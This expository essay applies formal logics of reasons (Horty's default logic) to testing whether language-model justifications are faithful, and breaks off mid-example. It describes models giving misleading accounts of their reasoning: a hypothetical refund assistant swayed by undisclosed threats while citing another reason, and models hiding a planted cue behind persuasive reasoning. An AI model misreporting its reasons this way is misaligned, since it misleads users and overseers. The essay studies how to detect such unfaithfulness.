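# Using Formal Logics of Reasons to Check the Justifications AI Systems Give

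## What a justification claims and what it means for one to be faithful

A logic of reasons is a formal account of how considerations for and against something combine to support a conclusion or an action. The best developed one is by the American philosopher John Horty, who adapted it from default logic, a system that the computer scientist Ray Reiter published in 1980 for drawing conclusions from rules that have exceptions. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely give reasons for their answers, and people who rely on the answers want to know how far to trust the reasons. A new way to check is to use a logic of reasons to work out what a model's stated reasons imply for other cases, and then run the model on those cases to see whether it behaves accordingly.

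Suppose a shop uses a language model to sort refund requests, and the model writes about one of them: "I recommend a refund. The customer wrote two days after the 30-day limit, but the kettle arrived broken, and that matters more." This is a justification, the reasons a system offers for its answer or action. It contains a reason against the refund (the late request), a reason for it (the broken kettle) and a claim of priority, that the second reason is stronger. Philosophers say that a reason outweighs or rebuts a weaker reason for a conflicting conclusion. Each reason relies on what Horty calls a default, a rule that holds in ordinary cases but allows exceptions, such as "if goods arrive broken, then normally the shop refunds them".

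A justification is well formed if the reasons as stated lead to the recommendation. The model's reasons do, but they would not if the priority were reversed. Whether the justification is good is a separate question, which depends on whether the kettle really was broken and whether a broken kettle really does matter more than a missed deadline. A third question is whether the model acted on these reasons. Suppose the customer also threatened to post a one-star review, and the model recommends refunds to everyone who makes that threat. The justification is still well formed and may still be good, but it is false as an account of where the recommendation came from.

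### Three kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a British Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she then tells Parliament that the tax will reduce obesity, her statement is true and favours the tax, but it is a lie as an account of her motivation.

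Explanatory reasons are the facts that explain an action, whether or not they favoured it or the agent had them in mind. Othello's case shows why they need a separate category. He kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. Her infidelity is his motivating reason, although it never happened. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believes it happened, and there is no normative reason for the killing. The three kinds of reason can also differ in the kettle case. If the customer lied about the damage, the model may have acted on exactly the reason it stated, even though that reason was false. A full explanation of the output might also mention the model's training, which neither favours a refund nor appears among the considerations in the request.

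Someone can also have two reasons for an act and act on only one of them, a point that Donald Davidson used in 1963 to argue that motivating reasons are causes. And a person who acts despite a reason against doing so may still have given that reason some weight. In the model's justification, the sentence about the 30-day limit implies that the model gave lateness some weight. If lateness never changes the model's recommendation, no matter how weak the complaint is, that part of the justification is unfaithful.

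Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people subject to automated decisions need a justification, and that a justification requires only normative reasons, not the reasons that motivated the decision. They compare the reader of an AI decision to an appeals judge, who reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without trying to discover what really moved that judge. On their view, a patient placed low in the queue for a kidney should get a moral case for that placement, which an account of the algorithm's inner workings would not supply.

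This seems right about the kidney queue, where others can inspect the pattern of outcomes and argue about it. It is less convincing where people use a justification to predict what the system will do next. If a shop believes the system gave a refund because the kettle was broken, when in fact the customer's threat decided it, the shop will be surprised when the next customer makes a threat and gets a refund for a working kettle. Babic and colleagues allow that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to the appeals judge, and an undisclosed threat that settles the outcome looks much like a bribe.

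### Having a reason and basing a belief on it

Epistemologists have met the same problem with belief. A person can have excellent evidence for something but believe it on other grounds. The "basing relation" holds between a reason and a belief when the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. According to Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, it marks the difference between a justified belief and a merely justifiable one. *Epistemic Reasons II* connects this with the distinction between explanatory and motivating reasons. Bobby thinks he will see an old friend again because a fortune cookie said so. This is a terrible reason, but it is still his motivating reason. Jessie has a brain lesion that makes beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has these beliefs, but she has no motivating reason for them.

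Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason the basis of a belief. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists accounts that differ in what they require. Some require the reason to cause the belief, some require it to seem to the believer to be a good reason, and some require the believer to be disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. Another account appeals to what believers would say if asked. This last account doesn't help in checking an AI system, because it comes close to accepting the system's own report of its reasons.

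The causal accounts are more useful, and one of them is nearly an experimental protocol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* sets out Kevin McCain's 2012 proposal, which treats a cause as something such that changing it would change the effect. Roughly, a belief rests on a set of reasons R if

- every reason in R is a direct and actual cause of the belief, and
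- the reasons in R would keep the belief in place with all its other direct causes switched off.

For the kettle example, this means testing two edited versions of the customer's message. The first replaces the broken kettle with a working one and changes nothing else. The second keeps the broken kettle but removes the threat. If the recommendation changes with the first version but not the second, the model based it on the broken kettle. If it changes with the second but not the first, the model based it on the threat.

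If the broken kettle and the threat would each have been enough, deleting either one changes nothing, and a careless tester will conclude that neither mattered. McCain's definition therefore has to set such redundant causes aside. He also requires the cause to be direct, because of a case from Alvin Plantinga. Someone sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief, but it is not his evidence for it. Under this requirement, a conclusion several inferences away from its starting point no longer counts as based on it, which makes the definition awkward to apply to a model that writes out ten steps before answering.

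Keith Lehrer doubted that a reason must cause a belief in order to justify it. He imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes a client is innocent because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds and understands a complicated, correct argument for the client's innocence, but the crimes are so gruesome that the argument alone could never have persuaded him. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman replied that if the cards alone determine the belief, it seems wrong to call it knowledge or even a justified belief. This dispute matters less to someone auditing an AI system, because the lawyer would have followed the cards if they had pointed the other way, so his argument is a poor guide to what he will believe about the next client.

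*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the basing relation to language models and concludes that their outputs systematically lack it. It cites correct actions with faulty explanations, and correct diagnoses that do not lead to successful repairs. The faulty explanations are evidence against basing in the cases where they occur. The failed repairs are weaker evidence, since a mechanic can find a fault, believe the diagnosis for the right reasons and still lack the skill to fix it. Neither supports a verdict on model outputs in general, because whether a reason was the basis of an answer has to be judged case by case.

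### Whether a machine can have motivating reasons

All this assumes that it makes sense to speak of a machine's reasons. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) defend a deliberately minimal sense of doing so. On their "functional" account, a system's motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining its output, and the system need not be aware of anything.

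Baum and colleagues then ask what an explanation in terms of such reasons would have to contain. In their example, a hiring manager, Herbert, disagrees with a software recommendation about an applicant called April, who got into Yale because her mother bribed the school. The software treats the bribe as cancelling Yale as a reason to hire her, and also as a reason against hiring her, because it is evidence of poor integrity. Herbert agrees that the bribe cancels Yale, but he counts it in her favour because a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. If the software told him only that it would have recommended April had there been no bribe, that would be true, but he could not tell whether the bribe had counted against her, cancelled another reason, or done both. The difference matters because he accepts that the bribe cancels Yale but not that it counts against her.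 Baum and colleagues conclude that an explanation must identify which information served as a reason, which information modified other reasons, and how strong the reasons were. They suggest Horty's formalism as one possible way to represent this.

Zerilli similarly argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that an explanation in terms of beliefs and reasons will often be enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, provided that the explanation tracks the system's behaviour. Graff (2025) disagrees with both proposals in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. To act for a reason is to treat something as counting in favour of the act, and Graff finds it unclear how an opaque model's internal states could amount to that attitude. If reason explanations are instead interpretations, they must present the decision favourably from the decider's own point of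 view, which requires a decider with recognisable concerns and beliefs.

Graff may well be right about reasons in the full sense. But the tests on the kettle message require reasons only in a thin sense, in which a piece of information did or did not make the difference. The objection still supports a warning about the word "reason", which can lead users to expect a colleague with concerns like their own and to rely on the system too much.

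### Faithful and plausible reasoning

Many models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) gives a simple example. A user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Writing the steps often improves the answer because it breaks the problem into smaller ones. The steps also look like a record of how the model reached its answer.

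A justification may not describe how the model reached its output. For example, if the prompt contains the false hint that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32, a model may copy 32 into its last step and never mention the hint. Faithfulness is the degree to which a justification reports the considerations that actually produced the output, while plausibility is how convincing it looks to a reader. The two can vary independently, and experiments have found models giving detailed, persuasive reasoning for answers that were determined by a planted cue.

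Barez and colleagues use "faithful" more broadly. They require a faithful chain of thought to be sound by the standards of good reasoning, to have steps that causally affect the answer, and to disclose all the relevant causes. Because they require soundness, a model that accurately reports its bad reasoning would count as unfaithful, even though the report gives an auditor what he needs to find the mistake. The narrower sense separates the quality of a justification from its accuracy as a report.

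The difference between a fluent justification and a faithful one is clearest in ethics, where fluent answers are easy to produce and there is often no answer key. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) points out that if moral justifications can be fluent without any causal connection to a model's outputs, grading those justifications for moral maturity may not measure what it is meant to.

By contrast, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the complaint that language models "cannot explain themselves" confuses explanation with tracing a mechanism, since people cannot report their neural activity either. On this view, an explanation should give reasons that would make the answer make sense if they were true. The paper is right that a faithful justification need not describe a network's activations, and "the kettle arrived broken" is the right kind of reason to cite. But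 such reasons are easy to produce, and the corrupt Chancellor has plenty of them. For a justification to be faithful, the consideration it cites must also have made the difference, which one can check without examining the network's internals.

### Defeasible reasoning and the scales

The kettle justification is defeasible, which means that its premises support its conclusion but further information could overturn it. It is therefore not a proof, even if every word of it is true. Deductive logic is monotonic, so whatever follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. Defeasible reasoning is nonmonotonic. If a photograph shows the customer dropping the kettle on her doorstep before she opened the box, the case for a refund fails, even though the kettle is still broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the idea to Aristotle, who observed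 that everyday generalisations hold only "for the most part". In the twentieth century, Roderick Chisholm argued that a thing's looking red is a good reason to believe it is red, until one learns that all the light in the room is red. H. L. A. Hart found the same pattern in law, where an agreement can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of exceptional circumstances. Artificial intelligence researchers needed defeasible reasoning from the 1960s on, because a program that plans its actions has to presume that most things will stay as they are.

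Most people who think about conflicting reasons think of weighing them. The classic statement of this idea is a letter Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1772 to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who faced a difficult decision. Franklin explained that he divided a sheet of paper into two columns, headed Pro and Con, and noted down considerations over three or four days. Then he estimated their weights and struck out those that balanced, sometimes one reason on each side, sometimes one reason for and two against. He chose the side that had reasons left. He called this method "prudential algebra", though he admitted that reasons can't be weighed with the precision of algebra.

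The philosopher John Broome gives the picture its most general form. On his account, what you ought to do has a "weighing explanation", in which some considerations count for the act and others count against it. The weights need not be numbers or combine by addition, which protects the picture from some obvious counterexamples. Horty objects in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) that this generality also leaves the picture close to empty, because nobody has said what the weights are or what function combines them. Knowing that some weights, combined in some way, favour the refund does not help anyone check the claim in the model's justification that the broken kettle "matters more".

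Weighing does not seem to fit some cases at all. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) imagine that Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and that Rachael then tells you that Eric cannot tell birds from other things. You lose your reason to think that Tweety is a bird without gaining a reason to think it isn't one, since Rachael has no idea what Tweety is. Logicians call this undercutting, and the bribe undercut the reason provided by April's Yale degree in the same way. Weighing also has to happen in the right order. Suppose you have promised to meet Emma for lunch and you see your friend Max drowning in a canal. Your reasons to meet Emma and to save Max compete only if you cannot do both, and you may first have to weigh other reasons, about the available transport for example, to settle whether you can.

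Nair and Horty want a logic of reasons to describe how given reasons support conclusions. It need not determine which reasons there are, just as ordinary logic does not determine which premises are true. Horty's theory and the philosopher John Pollock's earlier one share a principle: if X is a reason for Y, and X holds, then one should accept Y, unless a stronger reason for a conflicting conclusion rebuts X or something else undercuts it. An ordering of the underlying rules by strength takes the place of Franklin's weights.

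## How default logic gets from reasons to a conclusion

Horty took both the rules and their ordering from computer science. Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), the technical report behind the 1980 article, proposed a logic for reasoning about a world that is only partly described. A rule in this logic has the form A : C / B, which means that if you believe A, and C is consistent with everything you believe, you should also believe B. In the most common kind of rule, called normal, C is the same as B. For example, "birds fly" means that if you believe Tweety is a bird, and nothing you believe rules out that it flies, you should believe that it flies.

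This looks circular, because what your beliefs rule out depends on which other defaults you have used, and whether you could use those may depend on this one. Reiter's solution was to guess a set of beliefs, E, and check it. To do this, you rebuild the beliefs from the known facts, using ordinary logic and every default whose premise you have reached and whose conclusion does not contradict E. If you end up with exactly E, it is an "extension", a set of beliefs that an ideal reasoner might settle on.

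Now suppose Tweety is a penguin, and we add the rule that penguins don't fly. With normal defaults, Reiter's method gives two extensions, one in which Tweety flies and one in which he doesn't, because nothing marks the penguin rule as stronger. One remedy is to write the exception into the rule about birds, so that it applies only if "Tweety flies and is not a penguin" is consistent with what you believe. But then you also have to write in other exceptions, such as ostriches and birds with broken wings.

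Horty keeps the normal defaults and adds the ordering. Reiter defined the final beliefs directly, while Horty first asks which defaults a reasoner should rely on and then derives the beliefs from them. Parent (2011), in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, describes this as recasting Reiter's logic in the language of philosophers who take reasons as the basic normative concept. Horty's approach also suits the justifications that language models write, which tend to give a few reasons and their relative importance, and almost never list every exception.

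### The definitions

Horty writes a default theory with fixed priorities as ⟨W, D, <⟩.

- W is a set of ordinary statements, the facts that the reasoner takes as given.
- D is a set of defaults. A default δ = A → B has a premise A, written Prem(δ), and a conclusion B, written Conc(δ).
- < is the priority ordering, and δ₁ < δ₂ means that δ₂ is stronger than δ₁.

The ordering is transitive, and no default is stronger than itself. It need not rank every pair of defaults, and Nair and Horty give two grounds for this. Some reasons seem impossible to compare, like those of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Others are equally strong, like the reasons you have if you promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins.

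A scenario S is any selection of defaults from D, and Conc(S) is the set of those defaults' conclusions. Most scenarios are bad, and Horty uses three tests to find the good ones. In the formulas below, ⊢ means "entails by ordinary logic" and ¬ means "not".

Triggered(S) = {δ ∈ D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ)}

A scenario triggers a default if the facts, together with the scenario's conclusions, entail the default's premise. Horty takes reasons to be the premises of triggered defaults. For example, the default about penguins gives you no reason to believe anything about a robin, because nothing entails that the robin is a penguin.

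Conflicted(S) = {δ ∈ D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}

A default is conflicted if the facts and the scenario's conclusions already entail the opposite of what it supports.

Defeated(S) = {δ ∈ D : for some δ′ ∈ Triggered(S), δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}

A default is defeated if the scenario S triggers a stronger default whose conclusion, given the facts, contradicts that of the first. This makes the idea of outweighing precise. The definition includes the facts because in some cases, like that of Max and Emma, the conclusions conflict only because of the circumstances. The stronger default does not have to belong to S, so a reasoner cannot escape a strong objection by leaving it out of S.

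Binding(S) = {δ ∈ Triggered(S) : δ ∉ Conflicted(S) and δ ∉ Defeated(S)}

The binding defaults are those that pass all three tests, and their premises are the good reasons, relative to S. A scenario is proper, on Horty's first definition, if

S = Binding(S).

In a proper scenario S, the reasoner relies on exactly the defaults that are binding given what they rely on. The extension of S is E = Th(W ∪ Conc(S)), where Th(X) is the set of everything that follows from X by ordinary logic. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) builds on the same framework for an artificial agent that learns by trial and reward.

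### Tweety the penguin

With ⇒ for an "if–then" that has no exceptions, the theory is:

W = {Penguin, Penguin ⇒ Bird}
δ₁ = Bird → Flies
δ₂ = Penguin → ¬Flies
δ₁ < δ₂

Two defaults give four possible scenarios. The facts alone entail both "Penguin" and "Bird", so both defaults are triggered in all four. Since δ₂ is stronger than δ₁ and contradicts it, δ₁ is also defeated in all four, and only the conflicts differ between scenarios.

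| Scenario S | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ (no defaults) | δ₁, δ₂ | none | δ₁ | δ₂ | no |
| {δ₁} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₁ | none | no |
| {δ₂} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | δ₁ | δ₂ | yes |
| {δ₁, δ₂} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | none | no |

A reasoner who relies on neither default ignores a good reason, because δ₂ is binding. One who relies only on δ₁ believes that Tweety flies. That belief conflicts with δ₂, but δ₂ still defeats δ₁, so neither default is binding. If the reasoner relies only on δ₂, the binding defaults are exactly the ones selected. Relying on both produces a contradiction, which entails everything, including the opposite of each default's conclusion, so neither is binding. So {δ₂} is the only proper scenario, and the reasoner concludes that Tweety is a penguin and a bird and does not fly.

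If you know only that Tweety is a bird, nothing triggers δ₂, so the only proper scenario is {δ₁} and you conclude that Tweety flies. If you then learn that he is a penguin, you no longer draw that conclusion, which makes the logic nonmonotonic.

δ₁ remains triggered even in the proper scenario. Tweety's being a bird is still a reason to think he flies, but a stronger reason outweighs it. The kettle justification has the same structure, with "late → no refund" as the weaker default and "broken → refund" as the stronger.

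### Nixon, and what to conclude when reasons tie

Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, and that neither rule is stronger:

W = {Quaker, Republican}
δ₁ = Quaker → Pacifist
δ₂ = Republican → ¬Pacifist
< is empty

Every scenario triggers both defaults, and without priorities neither can be defeated. If the reasoner relies on neither default, both are binding, so the empty scenario is not proper. If they rely on both, the conclusions contradict each other, so both defaults are conflicted and neither is binding. If they rely on δ₁ alone, they conclude that Nixon is a pacifist, so δ₂ is conflicted and only δ₁ is binding. The same reasoning applies to δ₂ alone, so there are two proper scenarios, with opposite conclusions.

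Thomason points out in a review of *Reasons as Defaults* that Reiter had already dropped the assumption that a theory has a single set of consequences. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty considers three ways to handle a theory that has several.

The reasoner can pick one proper scenario. Horty thinks this is sensible but hard to turn into a logic, because the theory does not determine which one to pick.

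A credulous reasoner gives some weight to whatever appears in at least one extension. For beliefs, this is absurd if it means believing both that Nixon was a pacifist and that he wasn't, though one could make the weaker claim that each is believable. Credulous reasoning works better for action. If you have promised dinner to both twins, it follows in a credulous logic that you ought to dine with the first and that you ought to dine with the second, which roughly matches how the situation feels. Many philosophers deny that oughts can conflict, all things considered. Thomason judges that Horty shows that their arguments fail, and that an ethics with such conflicts and one without them are both viable.

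A sceptical reasoner accepts only what all the extensions share. Such a reasoner has no view on whether Nixon was a pacifist. In the twins example, both extensions imply that you ought to dine with one twin or the other, so the reasoner accepts that but doesn't conclude which twin it should be.

The sceptical answer is the most popular and gives the cleanest notion of consequence, but it helps less when a decision has to be made. A shop must either refund the kettle or not, and Thomason notes that the part common to several alternative plans may not even be a coherent plan. In practice, a system facing tied reasons will pick one scenario, so its justification should be read as showing that its reasons allow the conclusion, not that they require it. If the model had written only "the request was late, but the kettle arrived broken, so I recommend a refund", without saying which reason matters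 more, its reasons would have been just as consistent with refusing the refund.

Scepticism has another difficulty when the extensions reach the same conclusion through incompatible arguments. Suppose that Nixon's being a Quaker suggests he was a dove, his being a Republican suggests he was a hawk, and both doves and hawks are politically extreme. Both extensions then contain the claim that he was politically extreme, but they share no argument for it. Logicians call this claim a floating conclusion, and most of them accept such conclusions.

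Horty doubts that we should accept a conclusion just because it holds in every extension. In his example, you want a yacht that you can afford only if you inherit half a million dollars, and you would lose a large deposit if the money failed to arrive. Each of your parents has half a million. Your brother tells you that your father is leaving his money to him and your mother is leaving hers to you. Your sister tells you that your mother's money is going to her and your father's to you. Both siblings are normally reliable. There are two extensions, one based on your brother's account and the other on your sister's. You inherit half a million in both, but it isn't clear that you should pay the deposit.

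Accepting the floating conclusion assumes that one extension or the other is entirely right, but two witnesses who contradict each other may both be wrong. Sometimes the assumption is reasonable. In an example from the legal theorist Henry Prakken, Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland but has a Norwegian name, and he probably likes ice skating whether he is Dutch or Norwegian. Horty leaves open how to tell the two sorts of case apart. A justification of the form "whichever account is true, the answer is the same" therefore needs careful checking, even if its logic looks simple.

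### Why Horty calls the definitions preliminary

Horty calls his definitions of defeat and of a proper scenario preliminary. They work for a wide range of ordinary examples, but each has a known fault.

The definition of a proper scenario mistakenly lets reasons support themselves. Suppose W contains nothing relevant and there are two defaults: if the customer is honest, her story is true, and if her story is true, she is honest. A reasoner who relies on both concludes that she is honest and her story is true. Those conclusions trigger both defaults, and nothing conflicts with or defeats either default, so the scenario equals its own set of binding defaults even though there is no evidence for either conclusion. Horty's own example is simpler, with a single default A → A.

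His remedy is to make the reasoner build the scenario up from the facts in stages:

S₀ = ∅
Sᵢ₊₁ = {δ ∈ Triggered(Sᵢ) : δ ∉ Conflicted(S) and δ ∉ Defeated(S)}

S is now proper if it is the union of all these stages. The reasoner begins with no defaults and at each step adopts those that the previous stage triggers, provided the finished scenario S neither conflicts with nor defeats them. The reasoner never adopts the honest customer's defaults, because the facts alone trigger neither. The Tweety and Nixon examples give the same results as before.

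The staged definition also ties Horty's logic closely to Reiter's. *Believing in Default Rules*, by Andersen and Rendsvig, reports two of Horty's theorems. If the priority ordering is empty, his extensions are exactly Reiter's. If there are priorities and finitely many defaults, each of his extensions is still one of Reiter's, so priorities can eliminate some of Reiter's extensions but can't add new ones.

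The preliminary definition of defeat is faulty because it compares defaults one pair at a time, and several strong reasons may contradict a weaker one only when taken together. Suppose a soldier has three orders. The Captain says that the heating and the lights must not both be on. The Major, who outranks the Captain, says to turn on the heating. The Colonel, who outranks both, says to turn on the lights. The soldier should obviously obey the Major and the Colonel. But neither of their orders contradicts the Captain's by itself, so under the preliminary definition neither order defeats the Captain's. The definition therefore allows three proper scenarios, one for each pair of orders, including one in which the soldier obeys the Captain and the Major but disobeys the Colonel.

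In the chapter of *Reasons as Defaults* on problems with priorities, Horty therefore refines defeat so that sets of defaults can do the defeating. Write X < Y when every default in Y is stronger than every default in X. A default δ is now defeated in S if there are sets D′ ⊆ Triggered(S) and S′ ⊆ S such that

- {δ} < D′ and S′ < D′,
- W ∪ Conc((S − S′) ∪ D′) is consistent, and
- W ∪ Conc((S − S′) ∪ D′) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ).

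In other words, δ is defeated if swapping some of the scenario's defaults for stronger ones that the scenario triggers gives a consistent result that contradicts δ. If the soldier is relying on the orders of the Captain and the Colonel, swapping the Captain's order for the Major's gives a consistent pair that puts both the heating and the lights on, so the Captain's order is defeated. The only proper scenario left is the one in which the soldier obeys the Major and the Colonel.

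The refinement has a drawback, which another of Horty's military examples shows. To fill in its details, suppose the soldier cannot guard both the gate and the bridge. The Captain orders him to guard the gate. The Major orders him to guard the bridge. The Colonel orders him not to guard the bridge if he guards the gate. The Colonel's order is odd, since the soldier cannot do both anyway, but an officer could still give it. The Major outranks the Captain, so intuitively the soldier should guard the bridge, and the Colonel's condition is never met.

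The refined definition also allows a second proper scenario, in which the soldier guards the gate, relying on the orders of the Captain and the Colonel. Replacing the Captain's order with the Major's would combine the Major's "guard the bridge" with the Colonel's "don't", which is inconsistent, so the replacement doesn't defeat the Captain's order. The preliminary definition rules out this scenario because it lets the Major's order defeat the Captain's directly.

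Horty finds the second scenario counterintuitive and says it is almost as if the reasoner had taken the defaults in the wrong order. In Andersen and Rendsvig's system, guarding the gate is instead the only reasonable outcome, because the system judges whole sets of defaults and the set that leads to guarding the gate includes the Colonel's order. I doubt many soldiers would agree, but the disagreement shows that priorities between single rules do not by themselves determine how to rank sets of rules. Few chatbot justifications will be this contorted, but anyone who automates the check should still record which definition they used, since the same stated reasons can pass under one and fail under the other.

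Andersen and Rendsvig raise a more basic objection, which applies to Reiter's logic as much as to Horty's. You and your aunt Petunia are the only guests invited to a wedding. If she goes, you have a reason to go, because you enjoy her company. If she doesn't, you also have a reason to go, because otherwise nobody will be there. You don't know what she will do. Intuitively, you should go, but in Horty's logic the facts trigger neither default, so nothing follows.

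Their alternative lets a reasoner believe the plain conditional behind a default even when nothing triggers the default. If you accept "if Petunia goes, I go" and "if she doesn't, I go", you can conclude that you will go. This makes the reasoner somewhat overconfident. Someone who accepts by default that a struck match lights will also believe, until they learn otherwise, that a struck wet match lights. The complaint matters for checking justifications because a model may give a legitimate argument by cases, for example that a refund makes sense whether the courier or the factory broke the kettle. A checker built strictly on Horty's definitions would reject that argument unless someone added a default for "the courier or the factory broke it".

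### What the logic takes as given

If we reverse the ordering in the Tweety example, so that the rule about birds is stronger than the rule about penguins, the only proper scenario leads to the conclusion that Tweety flies. The reasoning is as well formed as before, but the theory it starts from is wrong, and the definitions don't rule out such theories.

Nair and Horty list several sources of priorities. One is specificity, as when a rule about penguins takes precedence over a rule about birds because penguins are a kind of bird. Another is reliability. If a meteorologist says it will rain and a passer-by says it won't, you give more weight to the meteorologist. In practical matters, priorities can also come from authority, as when national law overrides state law or a Colonel's order overrides a Major's. People also argue about priorities, giving reasons for taking one reason more seriously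 than another. Horty's fuller theory represents these arguments with defaults about defaults.

Of these, only specificity can sometimes be determined from the rules themselves, and it doesn't help with the kettle, because broken goods are not a kind of late request. If a broken kettle matters more than a missed deadline, the reason must be consumer law, the shop's policy or somebody's judgment, and the reader can't tell which from the words "that matters more".

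It is even less clear where the defaults come from. Thomason observes that there is a good account of how people learn probabilities, but that a default is not a probability, even a very high one. He knows of no good theory of how a rational agent would acquire defaults. Because a default allows exceptions, it is hard to tell whether a case is evidence against the rule or just an exception. Testing a model's stated reasons raises the same problem. If a model's stated rule is to refund broken goods and it then refuses a refund for a broken toaster, it may never have followed the rule, or a stronger reason that it did not mention may have led to the refusal.

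## Undercutting, exclusion and reasoning about priority

So far the reasoner has started with the defaults already ordered. But if the model had written that the broken kettle matters more "because consumer law overrides shop policy", it would have given a reason for the ordering itself. Nair and Horty explain that this is awkward for a logic because the priorities guide the same reasoning that has to establish them. Pollock avoided the difficulty by treating the strength of each reason as fixed. Horty handles the circularity much as Reiter handled his, by guessing an answer and checking it.

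Horty first gives every default a name, so that a statement like δ₁ < δ₂ can be one of the facts or the conclusion of a default. A theory is now just ⟨W, D⟩, with no separate ordering. W includes two axioms that make < behave like a ranking:

δ < δ′ ⇒ ¬(δ′ < δ)
(δ < δ′ ∧ δ′ < δ″) ⇒ δ < δ″

Each scenario S then implies an ordering of its own, written <ₛ:

δ <ₛ δ′ if and only if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ δ < δ′

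S is proper for ⟨W, D⟩ if and only if it is proper, by the earlier definition, for ⟨W, D, <ₛ⟩. In other words, the reasoner picks some defaults, works out the ranking they imply, and checks that someone using that ranking would pick the same defaults.

### The mortgaged ship

Horty's main illustration is a legal dispute from Thomas Gordon's 1993 work on legal reasoning. A lender has taken possession of a ship in which it has a security interest, which is a right to the ship if the borrower does not pay. The question is whether the interest is "perfected", which roughly means that it holds against other creditors. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law, possession is enough to perfect the interest. Under the Ship Mortgage Act, an older federal law, the lender must also have filed certain documents, and this lender has not.

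Lawyers have principles for such conflicts, but here the principles conflict too. *Lex posterior* prefers the later law, which is the Code. *Lex superior* prefers the law with the higher authority, which is the Act. Suppose that there is also a reason to rank *lex superior* above *lex posterior*. With ⊤ for a premise that is always true, the defaults are:

δ₁ = Possession → Perfected (the Code)
δ₂ = ¬Filed → ¬Perfected (the Act)
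δ₃ = Later(δ₁, δ₂) → δ₂ < δ₁ (*lex posterior*)
δ₄ = Federal(δ₂) ∧ State(δ₁) → δ₁ < δ₂ (*lex superior*)
δ₅ = ⊤ → δ₃ < δ₄

The facts entail all five premises, so every default is triggered. The conclusions of the defaults in S = {δ₂, δ₄, δ₅} rank the Act above the Code and *lex superior* above *lex posterior*. Under that ranking, δ₂ defeats δ₁. Default δ₄ also defeats δ₃, because the first axiom makes their conclusions contradictory. The binding defaults are therefore exactly those in S, so S is proper and the lender's interest is not perfected.

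No other scenario passes. A lender who relies on {δ₁, δ₃, δ₅} has accepted that *lex superior* is the stronger principle, so δ₄ defeats δ₃ and the argument for the Code fails. The scenario {δ₁, δ₄, δ₅} fails because it uses the Code to decide the case while accepting a principle that ranks the Code below the Act.

If we delete δ₅, there are two proper scenarios, {δ₁, δ₃} and {δ₂, δ₄}, and the case is a tie like the one in the Nixon example. So the outcome depends on δ₅, which nobody has yet defended. The lender's lawyer can ask for a reason for δ₅, then for a reason for that reason, and so on, and the logic can accommodate however many answers are given.

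A justification is easier to check if it gives a reason for ranking one consideration above another, because that reason can be tested on other cases. For example, "consumer law overrides shop policy" also applies to a broken toaster from the clearance shelf.

### Two drugs and an antidote

Priorities settle conflicts between reasons, but an undercut reason fails without any conflict. Suppose an object looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. Horty considers two drugs, one of which makes red things look blue. If you have taken it, the object is probably not red, because a red object would look blue to you. Having taken this drug is a stronger reason to think the object is not red, so it rebuts the first reason. The other drug makes everything look red. Having taken it undercuts the first reason, because the object may well be red but its looking red is no longer a reason to think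 so.

*Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) defines undercutting precisely. If P is a reason for Q, an undercutting defeater is a reason to deny that P wouldn't be true unless Q were true. For example, learning that an object is under red lights undercuts the reason to believe it is red because it looks red, since it would look red even if it were white. *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* (Prakken and Horty) credits Pollock with introducing the distinction between rebutting and undercutting in 1970. Computer scientists developed a similar idea in 1979 for networks that store knowledge about kinds of things, but soon dropped it to keep their theories simple.

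Horty adds one word to the language, Out, where Out(δ) means that default δ is out of consideration. Like priority statements, Out statements can be facts or the conclusions of defaults. He then defines the excluded defaults and changes the definition of triggering:

Excluded(S) = {δ ∈ D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Out(δ)}

Triggered(S) = {δ ∈ D : δ ∉ Excluded(S) and W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ)}

The definitions of conflict, defeat and binding stay the same. But Horty takes reasons to be the premises of triggered defaults, so with this change an excluded default, unlike an outweighed one, provides no reason.

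The two drugs, and an antidote to the second, need four defaults:

δ₁ = LooksRed → Red
δ₂ = LooksRed ∧ BlueDrug → ¬Red, with δ₁ < δ₂
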